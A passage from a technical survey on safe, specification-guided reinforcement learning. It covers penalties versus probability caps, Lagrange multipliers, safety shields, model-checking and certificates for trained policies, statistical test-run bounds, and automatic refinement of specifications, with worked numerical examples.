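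The reward accounts for margins by treating the agent's position as if it were measured with noise. Suppose the target region runs from 3 to 5. An agent at 3 counts as inside with probability 0.5, an agent at 3.1 with probability 0.6, and an agent at 3.5 with probability 1. The machine uses these probabilities to assign a probability to each of the automaton's states, and the reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. Moving deeper into the region therefore raises the reward near the boundary but not further in, which limits the incentive to accept failures in some runs in exchange for wide margins in others.

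A policy that achieves the maximum return of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1. The converse need not hold, because a return of 1 requires full reward at every step. An agent that needs time to reach its first target will generally get a return below 1, even if it always satisfies the formula.

In the 2026 experiments, an agent had to move a cart, a robot arm or a robot hand past +3 and then past −3 without going beyond ±6. Robustness could not exceed 1.5, because the best turning point is 4.5, halfway between the target boundary and the unsafe region. In the harder version, the agent also had to return to between −2 and +2 within 30 steps of visiting either target. The comparison agents received robustness as their reward and either saw their last 5, 50 or 500 measurements or had a neural network with memory.

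On the easier version, the new method quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and outperformed the comparison agents in four of the five environments. On the harder version, those agents did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the best possible rate. A variant without the imagined noise satisfied the formula about as often but with smaller margins, so in these tests the automaton and its memory accounted for most of the success, and the grading mainly added a safety margin. The list has a fixed length (50 entries in the experiments), so a formula that starts many timers at once can overflow it.

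### Choosing a time for each subgoal

Meng and colleagues note that "eventually" doesn't specify a time. If a robot must visit A and B within 160 steps, both the order and the timing are left open. Their method, temporal grounded policy optimisation, picks specific times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, and trains a policy that takes this schedule as an input. The policy's value estimates then guide the search for better schedules. Because each "eventually" now has a fixed time, the reward can always refer to the next scheduled goal.

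That reward is a weighted sum. The agent earns 0.5 times its margin for the current subgoal at each step, 20 for completing a subgoal and 20 for completing all subgoals safely. It loses between 1.5 and 3.5, depending on the environment, for violating a constraint. The sum includes the robustness value only at the end of the run.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks in each of five environments. It succeeded in 86.5% of trials with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, where most earlier methods stayed below 10%. With a simple moving point, the best earlier method came close, at 84.1% to the new method's 87.5%. The earlier methods had ten attempts at each trial and kept the best, while the new method had one.

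They also removed parts of the reward in the moving-point environment to see which ones mattered:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness value only | 11.7% |
| With a penalty for violating constraints | 46.9% |
| With the penalty and the bonus for each subgoal | 49.8% |
| With the penalty and the margin for the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty and from using the margin for one subgoal at a time instead of a minimum over the whole task. But the designer now sets the weights by hand instead of deriving them from the formula, and no theorem guarantees that the policy with the highest reward has the highest satisfaction probability. The method also does not yet handle "or" or requirements such as "always eventually", and Meng and colleagues tested it with no more than five open times per formula.

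## Where a single reward falls short of an explicit constraint

A penalty subtracts reward for each failure, but many requirements limit the probability of failure. Such a limit is called a probability cap. For example, the owner of an unmanned ship might accept a 5% chance of losing it and want it to reach port as often as possible within that limit.

### A cap that no penalty can match

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states. At each step, the agent can wait in a safe state or try for the target. With the paper's parameter β at 0.1, an attempt reaches the target with probability 0.09, enters an unsafe state with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An agent that keeps trying therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1,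 which exceeds the 0.09 cap on failure.

Under a stationary policy, the agent tries with the same probability at every step. If that probability is above zero, the agent eventually succeeds or fails, and its 0.1 probability of failing exceeds the cap. Under the only stationary policy that meets the cap, the agent never tries, so it never reaches the target.

The agent can do much better by choosing once, at the start, whether to try. If it decides to try with probability 0.9 and sticks to its decision, it reaches the target with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fails with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Most of this gain comes from memory rather than randomization, since an agent that tries up to 21 times and then waits forever, without randomizing, succeeds with probability 0.802 and fails with probability 0.089.

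Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracts P for a failure. An agent that tries with probability q has an expected undiscounted return of q(0.9 − 0.1P).

| Penalty | Best q | Probability of success | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 9 | Any | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Above 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No penalty singles out q = 0.9. Discounting multiplies the whole return by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 9. Memory makes the better policy available but gives the agent no reason to prefer it. A designer who knew the transition probabilities could penalise a 22nd attempt, but would first have to work out the policy and then write it into the reward.

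A finite penalty can be enough for perfect safety because the right policy never incurs it. With the failure probability capped at 0.09, the right policy fails in 9% of runs, so it does incur the penalty. Any penalty that makes constant trying worse than waiting does the same to occasional trying.

A penalty P can still keep the failure probability under a cap if the agent can do nothing without any risk of failure. Doing nothing earns 0, so the best policy must earn at least 0, which means that its success probability is at least P times its failure probability. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the failure probability is at most 1/(P + 1). Without discounting, a penalty of 10.2 therefore enforces a cap of 0.09 whatever the transition probabilities are. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a related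 result for costs that build up over a run. If the state records the accumulated cost, every optimal policy meets the constraint once the penalty exceeds some bound. But such a policy may be far from the best one that meets the constraint. In the three-state example, a penalty of 10.2 stops the agent from ever trying.

### When the cap itself keeps the agent from acting

An explicit cap can also lead to inaction. Omidi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated ship that crosses a river in random wind. The ship must reach a port without hitting an island or leaving the navigable channel, and it can anchor safely in a patch of shallow water.

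| Cap on failure | Reaches port | Anchors forever | Hits island or leaves channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 15% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
| 35% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

Sailing for the port fails about a third of the time, so a ship whose chance of failure is capped at 5% mostly stays at anchor. The designer can at least see this trade-off before choosing the cap.

Omidi and colleagues find the best policy by linear programming. The unknowns include the long-run share of time that the agent spends on each action in each state. A ship that reaches the port or fails stays in that state, so its long-run share of time there equals the probability of ending up there, as with the average rewards described earlier. This makes both the objective and the cap linear. The resulting policy starts with one stationary policy and switches permanently to another at a random moment.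 In the three-state example, the agent has a 1.1% chance of giving up for good before each attempt, which again gives 0.81 and 0.09.

In the ship task, the advantage over a stationary policy was much smaller. The new policy was better than a stationary policy built from the same solution at nine of the 12 caps and equal at the other three. The share of runs reaching port rose from 62.0% to 66.9% in the largest percentage-point gain, and from 13.8% to 16.0% in the largest relative gain. The method also needs the transition probabilities. Omidi and colleagues estimated them on a grid, using 100 simulated samples per state and action, and their guarantee covers that grid model rather than the continuous system.

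When the process is known, linear programming can also handle caps on several kinds of failure at once in polynomial time, as Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) note in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*. Specifications that nest one probability requirement inside another are harder. Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm for some of them, but it is still unknown whether any algorithm can handle all such safety specifications.

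### A penalty that changes during training

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximise and one or more other quantities with limits. A common way to learn in one is to combine them into a single objective, called the Lagrangian:

expected reward − λ × (failure probability − cap).

λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each failure. After each round of training, the algorithm adds η × (measured failure rate − cap) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to 0 if the result is negative. The algorithm therefore adjusts the penalty based on the cap the designer chose.

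In the three-state example, let λ start at 0 and η be 1, and suppose the agent learns the best response to λ in every round. At first it always tries, so λ rises by 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 per round and takes 900 rounds to reach 9. Once λ passes 9, the agent stops trying. Its failure rate drops to 0, λ falls by 0.09, and the agent starts trying again for about nine rounds. In the long run it tries in nine rounds out of ten, so its average success and failure rates are 0.81 and 0.09, as they should be, but the policy in any one round either breaks the cap or never tries.

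In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same switching in a task with three rooms. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms, and as much of the rest as possible in a third room between them. It can solve the task by tossing a coin at each step to choose between the two available moves. With fixed weights, the agent either stays in one of the first two rooms forever, spends half its time in the middle room, or has no preference. In their experiment with a standard multiplier method, λ passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy changed only after about 390,000 because the agent had to relearn the other behaviour.

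Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also explain when a weighted reward and a constraint have the same solution. At the right λ, the best value of the Lagrangian always equals the best value of the constrained problem. In the three-state example, both are 0.81 at λ = 9. Every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at that λ, but other policies may too. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, that policy solves the constrained problem and the multiplier method approaches it. An ordinary reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, more than one policy must maximise the Lagrangian.

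One remedy is to save the policies from training and pick one at random for each run. This recreates the initial lottery but requires storing many neural networks, since averaging their parameters would not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy λ as an input and keep updating λ after deployment. In a test with four regions to monitor, the agent met the required share of time in each region in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. This works because the agent can make up for neglecting a region by visiting it more later. A ship cannot make up for hitting an island, so for irreversible failures the average has to be taken over many runs.

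Discounting can distort a constraint as well as a reward, because many constrained methods limit the discounted sum of costs. With γ at 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a failure, so a policy can stay within the limit while failing more often than the designer intended.

### Shields

Agents trained with penalties or multipliers learn about danger partly by failing. A shield instead checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result for perfect safety that a shield keeps every policy safe, and never interferes with an already safe one, if it permits an action only when all possible next states are in the viability kernel. In a finite process, building this shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not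 their probabilities.

A cap above zero is harder to enforce one action at a time. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. At the third, it fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does. If the cap is 0.2, a shield that uses only the current state permits the risky action at either of the first two points, because the probability of failure from that point is 0.19 if the agent makes any later choice safely. But an agent that takes both risks fails with probability 0.271. To enforce the cap, the shield has to track whether the agent has already taken the first risk.

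Even with memory, no shield can both enforce the cap and leave every safe policy unchanged. For example, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and the cap is 0.5. Each room has a safe action and a fatal action, which is certain to cause failure. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is safe. But when the agent is about to take that action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. Blocking the action would therefore interfere with a safe policy. If the shield instead permits it in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both will fail with probability 1. Heck and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for every cap strictly between 0 and 1.

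Two shields make an assumption about what the agent would have done elsewhere. The optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour. It adds up the extra risk on the current run and blocks risky actions once the total would exceed what the cap allows. In the three-state example, it lets an agent that always tries do so 21 times, then makes it wait. But if the agent tosses a coin between trying and waiting on the first step, and always tries after that, the shield never blocks it and the agent fails with probability 0.1. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour elsewhere. It always enforces the cap, but in this example it never lets the agent try.

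Heck and colleagues also build less cautious shields from records of an agent's choices. They add recorded choices to the set a shield permits one at a time, as long as the riskiest policy the shield would allow still meets the cap. They can extend the shield between episodes, but extending it during an episode can break the guarantee. These shields require the transition probabilities and can require many recorded choices.

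### Shields without a complete model

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of past runs. The designer must identify the unsafe and target states and know which transitions are possible. The method estimates an interval for each transition probability so that, with probability at least 0.9, every interval contains the true value. For a process with 800 possible transitions, their formula gives a margin of 0.22 on either side of the estimate after 100 observations of an action, and 0.022 after 10,000.

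The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. It permits an action only if the agent could still complete the reach-avoid task afterwards with a probability above a threshold. This guarantee ignores risks taken before the current state, so with a threshold of 0.8 the shield could permit both risky actions in the three-point example. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield permits the action that comes closest, along with any that are nearly as good.

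Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with two existing algorithms for improving on the policy that produced the data. They tested the combinations on random processes, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, running each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions generally performed better with little data, and the difference mostly disappeared as the datasets grew. In the maze, even the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average return than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every dataset size. On the frozen lake, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Like the filter for reachability described earlier, the shield cannot prevent an agent from postponing the goal forever.

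Other recent shields require different information. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the transition probabilities lie in given sets, and prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues implies that such a shield must use more information than the choices made on the current run. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities and recompute the shield while the agent explores, so they must balance safety against the need for more data. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model and records the remaining risk allowance in the state, but its safety during training depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues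 (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, also use a learned estimate, in their case of the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, their shield made training considerably safer than one that checks single steps, and the agents performed as well.

### Reaching the target at the lowest cost

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* reverses the roles of reward and specification. The agent must complete a reach-avoid task with probability at least p and should otherwise minimise a running cost, such as battery use. Minimising cost alone would often lead the agent to stand still.

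The method learns a discounted measure of success that is a proven lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. Discounting can make this bound far too low for long routes, so the method divides it by the average discount on successful runs. The two-route example, with γ at 0.9, shows why this correction is needed.

| Route | True probability | Lower bound | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
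| Short | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Long | 1 | 0.656 | 1 |

The lower bound ranks the routes in the wrong order, and the correction fixes the order. But the corrected number is only an estimate, no longer a guaranteed minimum probability. In states where this estimate is at least p, the algorithm reduces cost and increases the chance of success together. In other states, it tries only to increase the chance of success.

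The experiments set p to 0.5. The comparison methods included one with a fixed penalty weight and two constrained methods, RESPO and Sauté. The table gives the average cost over all runs.

| Method | Point robot | Aircraft | Hopping robot | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight | 236 | 203 | 107 | 122 |
| RESPO | 133 | 78 | 73 | 82 |
| Sauté | 74 | 44 | 57 | 51 |
| New method | 62 | 37 | 43 | 43 |

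The new method reached the target in about 78% of runs with the point robot, 89% with the aircraft, 94% with the hopping robot and 80% with the running robot. Sauté kept its costs low partly by staying in safe places and not finishing the task. The comparison puts the other methods at a disadvantage, because the paper reports only one penalty weight, 0.1, and it set the cost budget of the constrained methods to the average minimum cost that the new method had achieved.

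The threshold p did not work as a precise limit either. In the hopping task, the robot barely moved when p = 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply and added little success.

The measure of success includes a function that can vary with the robot's position outside the target, so it can give graded feedback before the robot gets there. When the experimenters replaced this function with a signal that came only at the target, the hopping robot's success rate fell from 94% to 32% and the running robot's from 80% to 44%.

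### Choosing between a price and a limit

A penalty is simpler than an explicit constraint. It works with any learning algorithm and needs no model or extra training loop. It is also better when the designer knows how bad a failure is relative to a success. If losing a ship cancels the value of five successful deliveries, then trying in the three-state example is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the agent should always try. Capping the probability of loss at 0.09 would keep one ship in ten at anchor for no benefit.

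Often nobody can say how large the penalty for failure should be, but a regulator or customer can name an acceptable failure rate. A constraint lets the designer use that rate directly, and it stays valid when other parts of the reward change. In the three-state example, doubling the reward for the target raises the threshold penalty from 9 to 18, so an agent that a penalty of 10 used to deter would now always try. The cap on the failure rate would remain 0.09.

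The multiplier method does not make training safe. The agent in the earlier calculation spent its first 900 rounds above the cap, which may not matter in a simulator. On a physical robot, a shield or a trusted backup controller can prevent failures from the start if the designer already knows enough about the system to build one, but the guarantee depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

A designer can also use potential-based shaping to speed up learning while a constraint limits the risk, because the shaping doesn't change which policies satisfy the constraint or which of those is best.

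## Checking whether the trained policy meets the specification

Even with a consistent reward, a trained policy can have a nearly optimal value and still fail its specification, like the agent on the ledge. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for learning from temporal-logic formulas usually give no formal guarantee about the trained policy, except possibly in finite systems.

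A designer has to measure directly whether the policy meets the requirement, because counting how often the agent picks the right action can mislead as well. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote the weights of small neural networks that drive a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its errors did not affect the outcome. After the language model edited the weights to correct those errors, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0.

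### Solving for the satisfaction probability

Once the policy is fixed, the decision process has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain. Let x(s) be the probability of reaching the target safely from state s. Then x is 1 at the target and 0 at the pit. In every other state, x(s) is the average of x over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state.

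Suppose the agent in the two-route example takes each route half the time. The corridor always leads to the target, so x is 1 in all three corridor states. At the start,

x(start) = 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95.

Setting x to 1 at the pit and 0 at the target instead gives the probability of falling in, which is 0.05.

The equations can have more than one solution. If the agent waits forever in some state, the equation there is x = x, which every number satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one. To find it, one first sets x to 0 in every state that has no path to the target.

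A probabilistic model checker does this for much larger systems. The designer describes the environment in a modelling language, such as the one used by the model checker PRISM. Gross uses COOL-MC, a tool that starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to. Another model checker, Storm, then computes the probability over the whole chain, with only a small numerical error. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the same tool to a policy for maintaining a network of bridges. The number of states and transitions limits the method, and the largest model in Gross's experiments had 16,496 states.

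A verification result covers only the specification that the designer checks. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four completed all three with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Those two went wrong in states after the second job, where the two-job task had already ended.

### Model checking an agent trained with shaping

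An exact answer can also be wrong about the real system if the chain leaves out something important. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) combined potential-based shaping with model checking. Their agent crossed a 6 × 6 grid while an adversary learned to collide with it. The agent received a reward of −1 per step, 100 at the goal and −100 for a collision, and each episode lasted at most 100 steps.

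One experiment compared ordinary Q-learning with three defences. Two used shaping, one with a potential based on the distance to the goal and the other with a potential based on the estimated chance of avoiding a collision. The third changed the learning algorithm so that the agent took its second-best action whenever the best one led into the adversary. After 2,000 episodes, a Markov chain was built from the agent's value table and checked with PRISM.

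| Defence | Collision rate in simulation | Probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps | Probability of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance potential | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Collision potential | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-best action | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the modified algorithm avoided collisions but never reached the goal, a failure that the collision rate alone would not have shown. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues concluded that none of the four agents was safe.

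The probabilities are doubtful because the chain's states include only the agent's location, not the adversary's. With the distance potential, the agent averaged about 29 per episode at the end of training. A successful episode earns at most 91 and a failed one at most −100, so the agent must have reached the goal in about two-thirds of episodes, unless that figure includes shaping terms. The probability of reaching the goal computed from the chain is 0.1. A chain built from the full state, as in Gross's 2026 experiments, avoids this problem.

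### Certificates for the computed probability

Model checkers are complicated programs and can contain errors. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in outside software as possible sources. They propose that the model checker output a certificate, which a much simpler program can verify.

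To certify an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, the model checker gives each state a number between 0 and 1, with 1 at the target. The verifier checks that every other state's number is at least the average of the numbers one step later. If so, no state's true probability of reaching the target exceeds its number. For the agent that takes each route half the time, the numbers 0.95 at the start, 1 in the corridor and 0 at the pit pass this test.

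For a lower bound, each state's assigned probability must be no greater than the average assigned probability one step later. This condition alone is not enough, because a state where the agent waits forever could be assigned probability 1 and pass. The certificate therefore also assigns each state a step count to the target. Every state with a positive probability must have a finite count that is at least one more than the smallest count among its possible next states. A state whose only successor is itself cannot meet this condition.

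Chatterjee and colleagues proved that such certificates exist for every finite decision process. They extended Storm to produce the certificates and used a proof assistant to verify the program that checks them. A certificate rules out errors in the calculation, but the model could still omit the adversary.

### Neural policies with continuous states

A car's speed and position can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot query the policy network in every state. It can instead group states into regions and work out which actions the network might choose in each one. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits each region until the network chooses the same action throughout.

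Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to policies that choose actions at random. For each region, they compute a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each action, and split the region if the limits are too far apart. They then assume the worst probabilities within these limits and the worst starting point within each region, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

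Grouping states can make the bound far too high. In one of Bacci and Parker's 2022 tests, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, the bound on the probability of failure was 0.63, because the rectangles grouped safe states with states near failure. With octagonal regions the bound was 0, so the policy was perfectly safe. A high bound therefore does not show that a policy is unsafe. The method was also slow. Within three hours, they could usually check no more than 7 steps of a cruise controller and 6 steps of a balancing pendulum.

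Abate and colleagues show that a policy's values can themselves be used to prove that it satisfies the specification. Their approach needs no regions and covers unending runs. Suppose the agent earns 1 on every step it spends in the target and never leaves once it arrives. With γ at 0.9, states in the target have a value of 10. A state's shortfall is 10 minus its value. In the loop example with q at 0.01, the start has a value of 0.83 and a shortfall of 9.17. After one more step, the expected shortfall is 0.99 × 9.17, or 9.08. The shortfall falls by about 0.09 per step on average until the agent reaches the target. Since it can never be negative, it cannot keep falling at this rate forever, so the agent must reach the target with probability 1.

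On the short route, the pit has a shortfall of 10 that never decreases, so the proof correctly fails. The loop's discounted value is a poor estimate of its satisfaction probability, but comparing values from one state to the next still gives the correct result.

Abate and colleagues prove a similar result for every ω-regular specification, provided the policy satisfies it with probability 1 and certain expected waiting times are bounded. They tested eight specifications on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, using for each one policy that always satisfied it and one that did not. The certificates were valid for all the satisfying policies and none of the others, and PRISM confirmed the verdicts. However, they calculated the values exactly and left neural estimates for later work. The method also cannot certify a policy whose satisfaction probability is less than 1, such as 0.95.

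### What test runs can establish

When no model is available, the designer can run the policy many times and count failures. A few runs without a failure are only weak evidence that the policy meets the specification. A policy that fails 10% of the time has a probability of about 0.04 (0.9³⁰) of passing 30 independent runs.

The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is the highest rate at which N independent runs would still have a 5% chance of producing no more failures than were observed. If none of the runs fail, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N.

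| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A reported success rate of 100%, like those in the aircraft tasks, therefore means little without the number of test runs. No number of runs without a failure can distinguish a perfect policy from a nearly perfect one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit on the failure rate is zero when no run fails. Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million runs would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

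The bound also assumes that the designer did not use the same runs to choose the policy. Suppose a designer saves 20 versions of the policy during training and tests each one 30 times. If every version fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 30 of its tests is 58%. The designer therefore needs fresh runs to test the version that passed.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of bound in *CORE-RL* to build an acceptance test for buyers who cannot inspect a policy's network. A run fails if the agent does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. They trained 12 policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three simulated robot tasks, and ran each policy 10,000 times. A policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, and only two did.

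In the simulated car task, the policy trained by proximal policy optimisation always completed the task but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of runs. Another policy failed in 4.6% of runs but was still rejected because its bound was 5.1%.

Average reward was much harder to bound than failure rate. In one test with slight noise in the robot's actions, 10,000 runs gave a failure rate of 10.9% with an upper bound of 11.6%. The same runs gave an average reward of 26 with a lower bound of −274, because that bound depends on the widest possible range of total reward.

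The results apply only to conditions like those in the test. When GS and colleagues added sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range, the car policy that had always completed its task failed in 70% of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies similar bounds for AI agents on multi-step tasks and warns that the bounds depend on assumptions about modelling and transfer that the audits do not test.

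Test runs also have to stop, so they can bound the probability of failing by a deadline but not the probability of ever failing. For example, an agent that enters an unsafe state with probability 1 in 20,000 per step has a 61% chance of completing 100 runs of 100 steps each without a failure, although it is certain to fail eventually if it runs forever. The same obstacle rules out PAC guarantees for unbounded safety.

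### Finding the cause of a failed check

A designer who has a model can find out why a policy falls short by computing two more probabilities. One is the highest probability of satisfying the specification that any policy can achieve, which model checkers can calculate directly. The other is the probability that a policy optimal for the reward satisfies the specification.

Suppose the two-route agent must succeed with probability at least 0.99, and training ends with the policy that takes each route half the time.

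| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable probability | 1 | 1 |
| Probability under the reward-optimal policy | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability under the trained policy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cause of the failure | Inconsistent reward | Incomplete learning |

The trained policy is the same in both columns, but the remedy depends on γ. More training should help when γ is 0.97. When γ is 0.9, more training would lower the satisfaction probability from 0.95 to 0.9, so the designer has to change the reward.

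If the best achievable probability is below the required probability, neither remedy can work. In one of Gross's environments, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.822. A designer who requires 0.9 has to relax the specification or change the environment.

Without a model, the designer can track both the return and the success rate during training. If the return rises while the success rate falls, the reward is probably inconsistent with the specification. A high original reward with no successes is weaker evidence of inconsistency. The soft actor-critic agent that never sent its two aircraft to their region earned a high original reward, even though its full reward favoured successful policies.

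### Refining the specification automatically

A specification can be satisfiable but too coarse for the agent to learn from. For example, an intermediate target may include a room with no way out. An agent that enters this room completes the current stage but can never finish the task.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, introduced a program called AutoSpec to repair such faults. It works with SPECTRL specifications, which it represents as a graph whose points are regions and whose links are reach-avoid tasks. When a learned policy completes a link too rarely, AutoSpec collects runs and tries four changes in order:

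1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and adds the areas where runs failed to the unsafe region.
2. It adds a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It divides the starting region into states that led to success and states that led to failure, and keeps only the former.
4. It looks for another route through regions already in the graph.

AutoSpec retrains the agent after each attempted change to the specification and keeps the first change that brings the success rate above a threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original.

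Despite this guarantee, the refined task may be impossible. In the two-route example, the start is the state just before every fall, so adding it to the unsafe region would leave no run that satisfies the specification. This is why AutoSpec has to test each change. No method can always find a refinement that works. Ambadkar and colleagues note that for general continuous systems, even deciding whether a given policy meets a reachability specification is undecidable.

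They tested the changes separately on navigation tasks, each designed to contain one fault.

| Fault | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target is a trap | Shrink the target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path is dangerous | Enlarge the unsafe region | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn at once | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting states | Restrict the start | 40% | 80% |

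AutoSpec's restriction of the starting states is an improvement if an earlier stage can steer the agent to the states that remain. If the environment chooses the starting state, the agent will still fail when it starts in one that AutoSpec removed. The designer should therefore check the final policy against the original specification, from all the original starting states.

In a larger test with 100 rooms, the agent had to pass through four stages, two of which offered a choice of intermediate region. With the learning algorithm DiRL, refinement raised the success rate from near zero to about 60%. On randomly generated layouts, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, while the average running time increased from 240 to 390 seconds. Ambadkar and colleagues estimated these rates by running the policy for each stage 1,000 times and multiplying the success rates along the best path. If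 each of four stages succeeds 88% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time, so it can remain unreliable even when every stage usually succeeds.

AutoSpec did not help when used with another algorithm, LSTS. LSTS trained on all the links at once, and the agent never completed the later ones. AutoSpec computes its changes largely from successful runs, so it lacked the data to change those links.
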